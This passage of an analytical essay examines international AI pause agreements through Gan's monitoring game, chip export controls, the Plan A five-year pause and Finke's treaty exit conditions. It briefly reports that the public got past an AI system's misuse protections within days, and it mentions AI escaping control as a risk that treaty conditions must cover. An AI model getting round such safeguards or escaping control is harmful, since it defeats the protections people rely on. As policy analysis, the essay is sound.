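|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
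| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing gives a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it gives 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect an ongoing secret advance, and w the response window, the number of months in which a response can still save the other country's position. Inspectors detect the advance in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The rival then restarts, and both countries get 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

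2.5 ≥ 3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)),

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w, where 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5).

Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will join unless 2.5 − 27m is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing, so the most that either will pay is 1.5. Combining the two conditions gives

27 × 0.383/w ≤ 1.5.

An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the window must be at least 6.89 months. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so an agreement is possible then.

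The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start would catch only 32% of secret advances in time. That is enough in theory because a country that cheated would lose 1.5 if caught in time and gain only 0.7 if not. A government that did not trust its estimate of the rival's motives would want better odds. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and neither country would sign an agreement that cost each of them 5.2.

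The threat to restart must also be believable. It is in this example, because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. Monitoring makes cooperation a stable outcome, but racing remains stable too. The two governments might sign the agreement and race anyway, because advancing is still each government's better choice if it expects the other to cheat.

### Why the response window shrinks

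A pause freezes capability, but both countries in Gan's model keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute. After two years, a follower that began to cheat would have 16 times its starting compute and would do its own research four times as fast. The gap between the two countries' best models would be the same as on the first day, but the follower could close it in less than half the time.

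| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but monitoring would cost more than either country would pay. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be possible through month 31.8. By then, the follower would need more time to catch up than remained in the planned 36-month pause, so the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start.

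If the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a violation, the last possible date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date falls to month 10.9. Doubling compute every three months instead of six also brings the date forward to month 10.9. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research could move the date to month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and both countries would have more to lose by ending it.

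If compute stopped growing, the window in this model would stop shrinking. That is a good reason to cap the production of chips as well as their use in training.

### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute are all assumptions, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The main example assumes that the follower has a constant 12-month window to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may last only to month 12.4. The model gives good reason to expect the window to shrink whenever compute grows during a pause, but much less reason to trust month 18.9 as the date the agreement would end.

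The danger from AI also affects the date, but governments that become more worried about AI will not necessarily find it easier to keep an agreement. The game's chances of catastrophe are much milder than those in Gan's own simulation, which puts the risk at 2.3% if both countries keep a 36-month pause and 80% if they race. With the simulation's figures, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather wait than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, the threat to restart becomes believable, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development has only a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement is over by month 0.1.

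The follower also might not gain much by cheating. In the simulation, a follower that advances from the first day and meets no response overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and reaches AI better than top human experts first, at month 39.6. The game therefore assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it before the leader recovered. If only the final winner matters, the follower has little reason to cheat, and the shrinking window matters less.

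More seriously, Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the danger of revealing secrets to inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this trade-off among the main challenges for AI agreements. Suppose that inspections exposed each country to a loss worth 0.5 in Gan's units. Each would then spend at most 1.0 on monitoring instead of 1.5, the window would have to be at least 10.3 months, and the agreement would fail just before month 6. A loss above 0.64 would prevent the agreement from starting. Inspection methods that reveal less could therefore prolong an agreement as effectively as methods that use fewer resources.

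The game leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race for no reason. It also covers only one round of decisions, but countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating.

### What chip controls change

The United States could gain more time to respond by slowing China's research or by keeping its own methods from leaking. In Gan's full model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter increases the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion increases it to 14.9.

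The US tightened its chip controls in late 2026. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If all Chinese research slowed by half and diffusion stayed the same, the simple formula would put the catch-up time at about 16 months instead of 12. One company's expectation is weak evidence for a slowdown of that size, and the rule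 is too new to have had much effect on finished models.

A longer lead makes an agreement easier to police but may make it harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. Gan's model supports the concern about second place. If the leader would hold 55% of strategic control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from breaking out, and the agreement can last only to month 10.8. It can last only to month 2.9 if the leader would hold 60%, but to month 25.7 if the follower would hold 55%.

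But closing the gap also carries risks. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could then start only if monitoring were cheaper than Gan assumes. The terms most likely to attract China, such as access to better chips, would also give the United States less time to respond if China broke the agreement.

### Plan A's five-year pause

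The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

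Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, gives four reasons to finish within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to break down. Training gets cheaper until academic computers are enough to build something dangerous. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible while people wait for AI that might help prevent them. Each country may also have hidden some chips.

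A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months. The best reason to think it could last is that a cheat would have little hardware. Gan's follower cheats with its whole national programme, whereas Plan A expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips and to follow new ones from the factory. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a project with the 1.5% that inspectors missed would run at about 12% of the normal speed, and the simple formula's catch-up time would grow from 12 months to about 26. The window would also shrink much more slowly, because the hidden project could not easily get new chips. Plan A estimates, more optimistically, that a hidden project would need over a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

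A government could instead use its declared data centres to cheat, by deceiving or expelling the inspectors. Plan A is more exposed to this than Gan's main example because by 2035 no country would have a clear lead. When rivals are equal, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead at once, and the response window is the time that country needs to make its lead decisive. Suppose this would take 12 months at the start of the pause. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, the agreement can last until month 12.4. In Plan A, compute grows by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2 a year after 2034. At those rates, with everything else unchanged, Gan's formula for equal rivals gives a limit of about 22 to 60 months. The pause could last its full five years only at the slowest growth rate.

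The window may also be much shorter than twelve months. In Forethought's calculation, the compute built up by 2033 shortens a year-long intelligence explosion to two weeks. The window would then be well below the 6.89 months that Gan's agreement requires, and ordinary monitoring followed by a restart would be too slow to deter cheating.

Plan A therefore relies on a harsher threat. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted messages. If either country cheated, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres.

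Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side is afraid to strike first, and the same fear could stop China from destroying American data centres after an American violation. China would lose its own data centres in return, and probably its chip factories and robots as well. Its compute would also fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, because each country would be left with its chips in storage, and China has a smaller share of those. The same problem arises in Gan's game when racing is too dangerous, since a threat deters nobody if carrying it out is worse than doing nothing. Forethought suggests that automated systems could order the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies.

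Forethought would rather start by halting the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly, which would leave less for a cheat to exploit. *additional research for plan a*, a follow-up from the AI Futures Project, accepts that limiting compute could be easier to enforce. Gan's result also supports this approach. But new methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought thinks progress through more compute is probably safer than progress through new methods.

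Other critics object to the politics of the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders, technology and relative power change. Each country would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how governments would monitor compute but not how they would make decisions. The two governments would need a procedure for raising the ceiling and another for ending the pause.

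### How an agreement would end

Finke proposes such a procedure for a cap on training compute. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Governments would then decide whether to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke prefers this to giving a council of experts the final say.

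The proposal partly follows the ozone treaties. Governments first promised only to study the problem, in the Vienna Convention of 1985, and agreed on limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so governments would agree on limits first and on the conditions for relaxing them later.

Past treaties are little help in writing those conditions. Finke examined eight earlier agreements and found none that specified an achievement that would end the agreement. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

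| Treaty | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years at least, then two years' notice | Some members broke its terms or spirit, and Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first | North Korea left in 2003, but many members reject its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
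| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Nobody has left, but Russia's president admitted to a violation |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Later treaties replaced it, and the last of them expired in 2026 |

The naval and missile treaties resemble an AI agreement most closely, because they limited weapons that nobody had yet built. Both ended when a major power decided the limits no longer suited it. An unlimited term did not keep the missile treaty in force or make the biological weapons treaty effective.

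Every exit condition that Finke considers has a weakness. Governments can easily tell when a fixed term has expired, but that doesn't show that AI has become safer, and companies that expect no renewal can prepare to resume at full speed. If the condition is a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wants to keep the ban could cause an incident. Governments could instead require a system that resists misuse, but tests of this can be misleading. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

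Since any condition will be open to dispute, the rule for what happens when governments disagree may matter more than the condition itself. Under Finke's proposal, a country that wants to resume development can refuse both the new conditions and an extension. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires unanimous consent for changes, so a country that wants the halt to continue can block any attempt to relax it. A government worried mainly about losing control of AI should prefer the draft, but one that fears being trapped in the halt is more likely to sign Finke's proposal.

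Finke would also let a member leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that was far behind, but acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when the work began could resume development before the outsider overtook them. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. If every country able to build frontier AI joined, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

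Four months is a reasonable notice period for responding to an outsider but too long for responding to a member that cheats. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese advance and had to wait four months before restarting, the agreement in Gan's main example could hold only until about month 4, instead of month 18.9. The treaty would need a separate rule that let members resume at once after a confirmed violation. It would also need a trusted way to confirm violations, or a country that wanted to leave could accuse its rival and skip the notice period.

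Finke's five-year term is also much longer than Gan's example can support. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling a restart before a cheat would have time to catch up. But a short term protects the leader only if the leader restarts when it ends. If governments keep renewing a six-month pause without knowing that one of them is cheating, the cheat will still have time to catch up.
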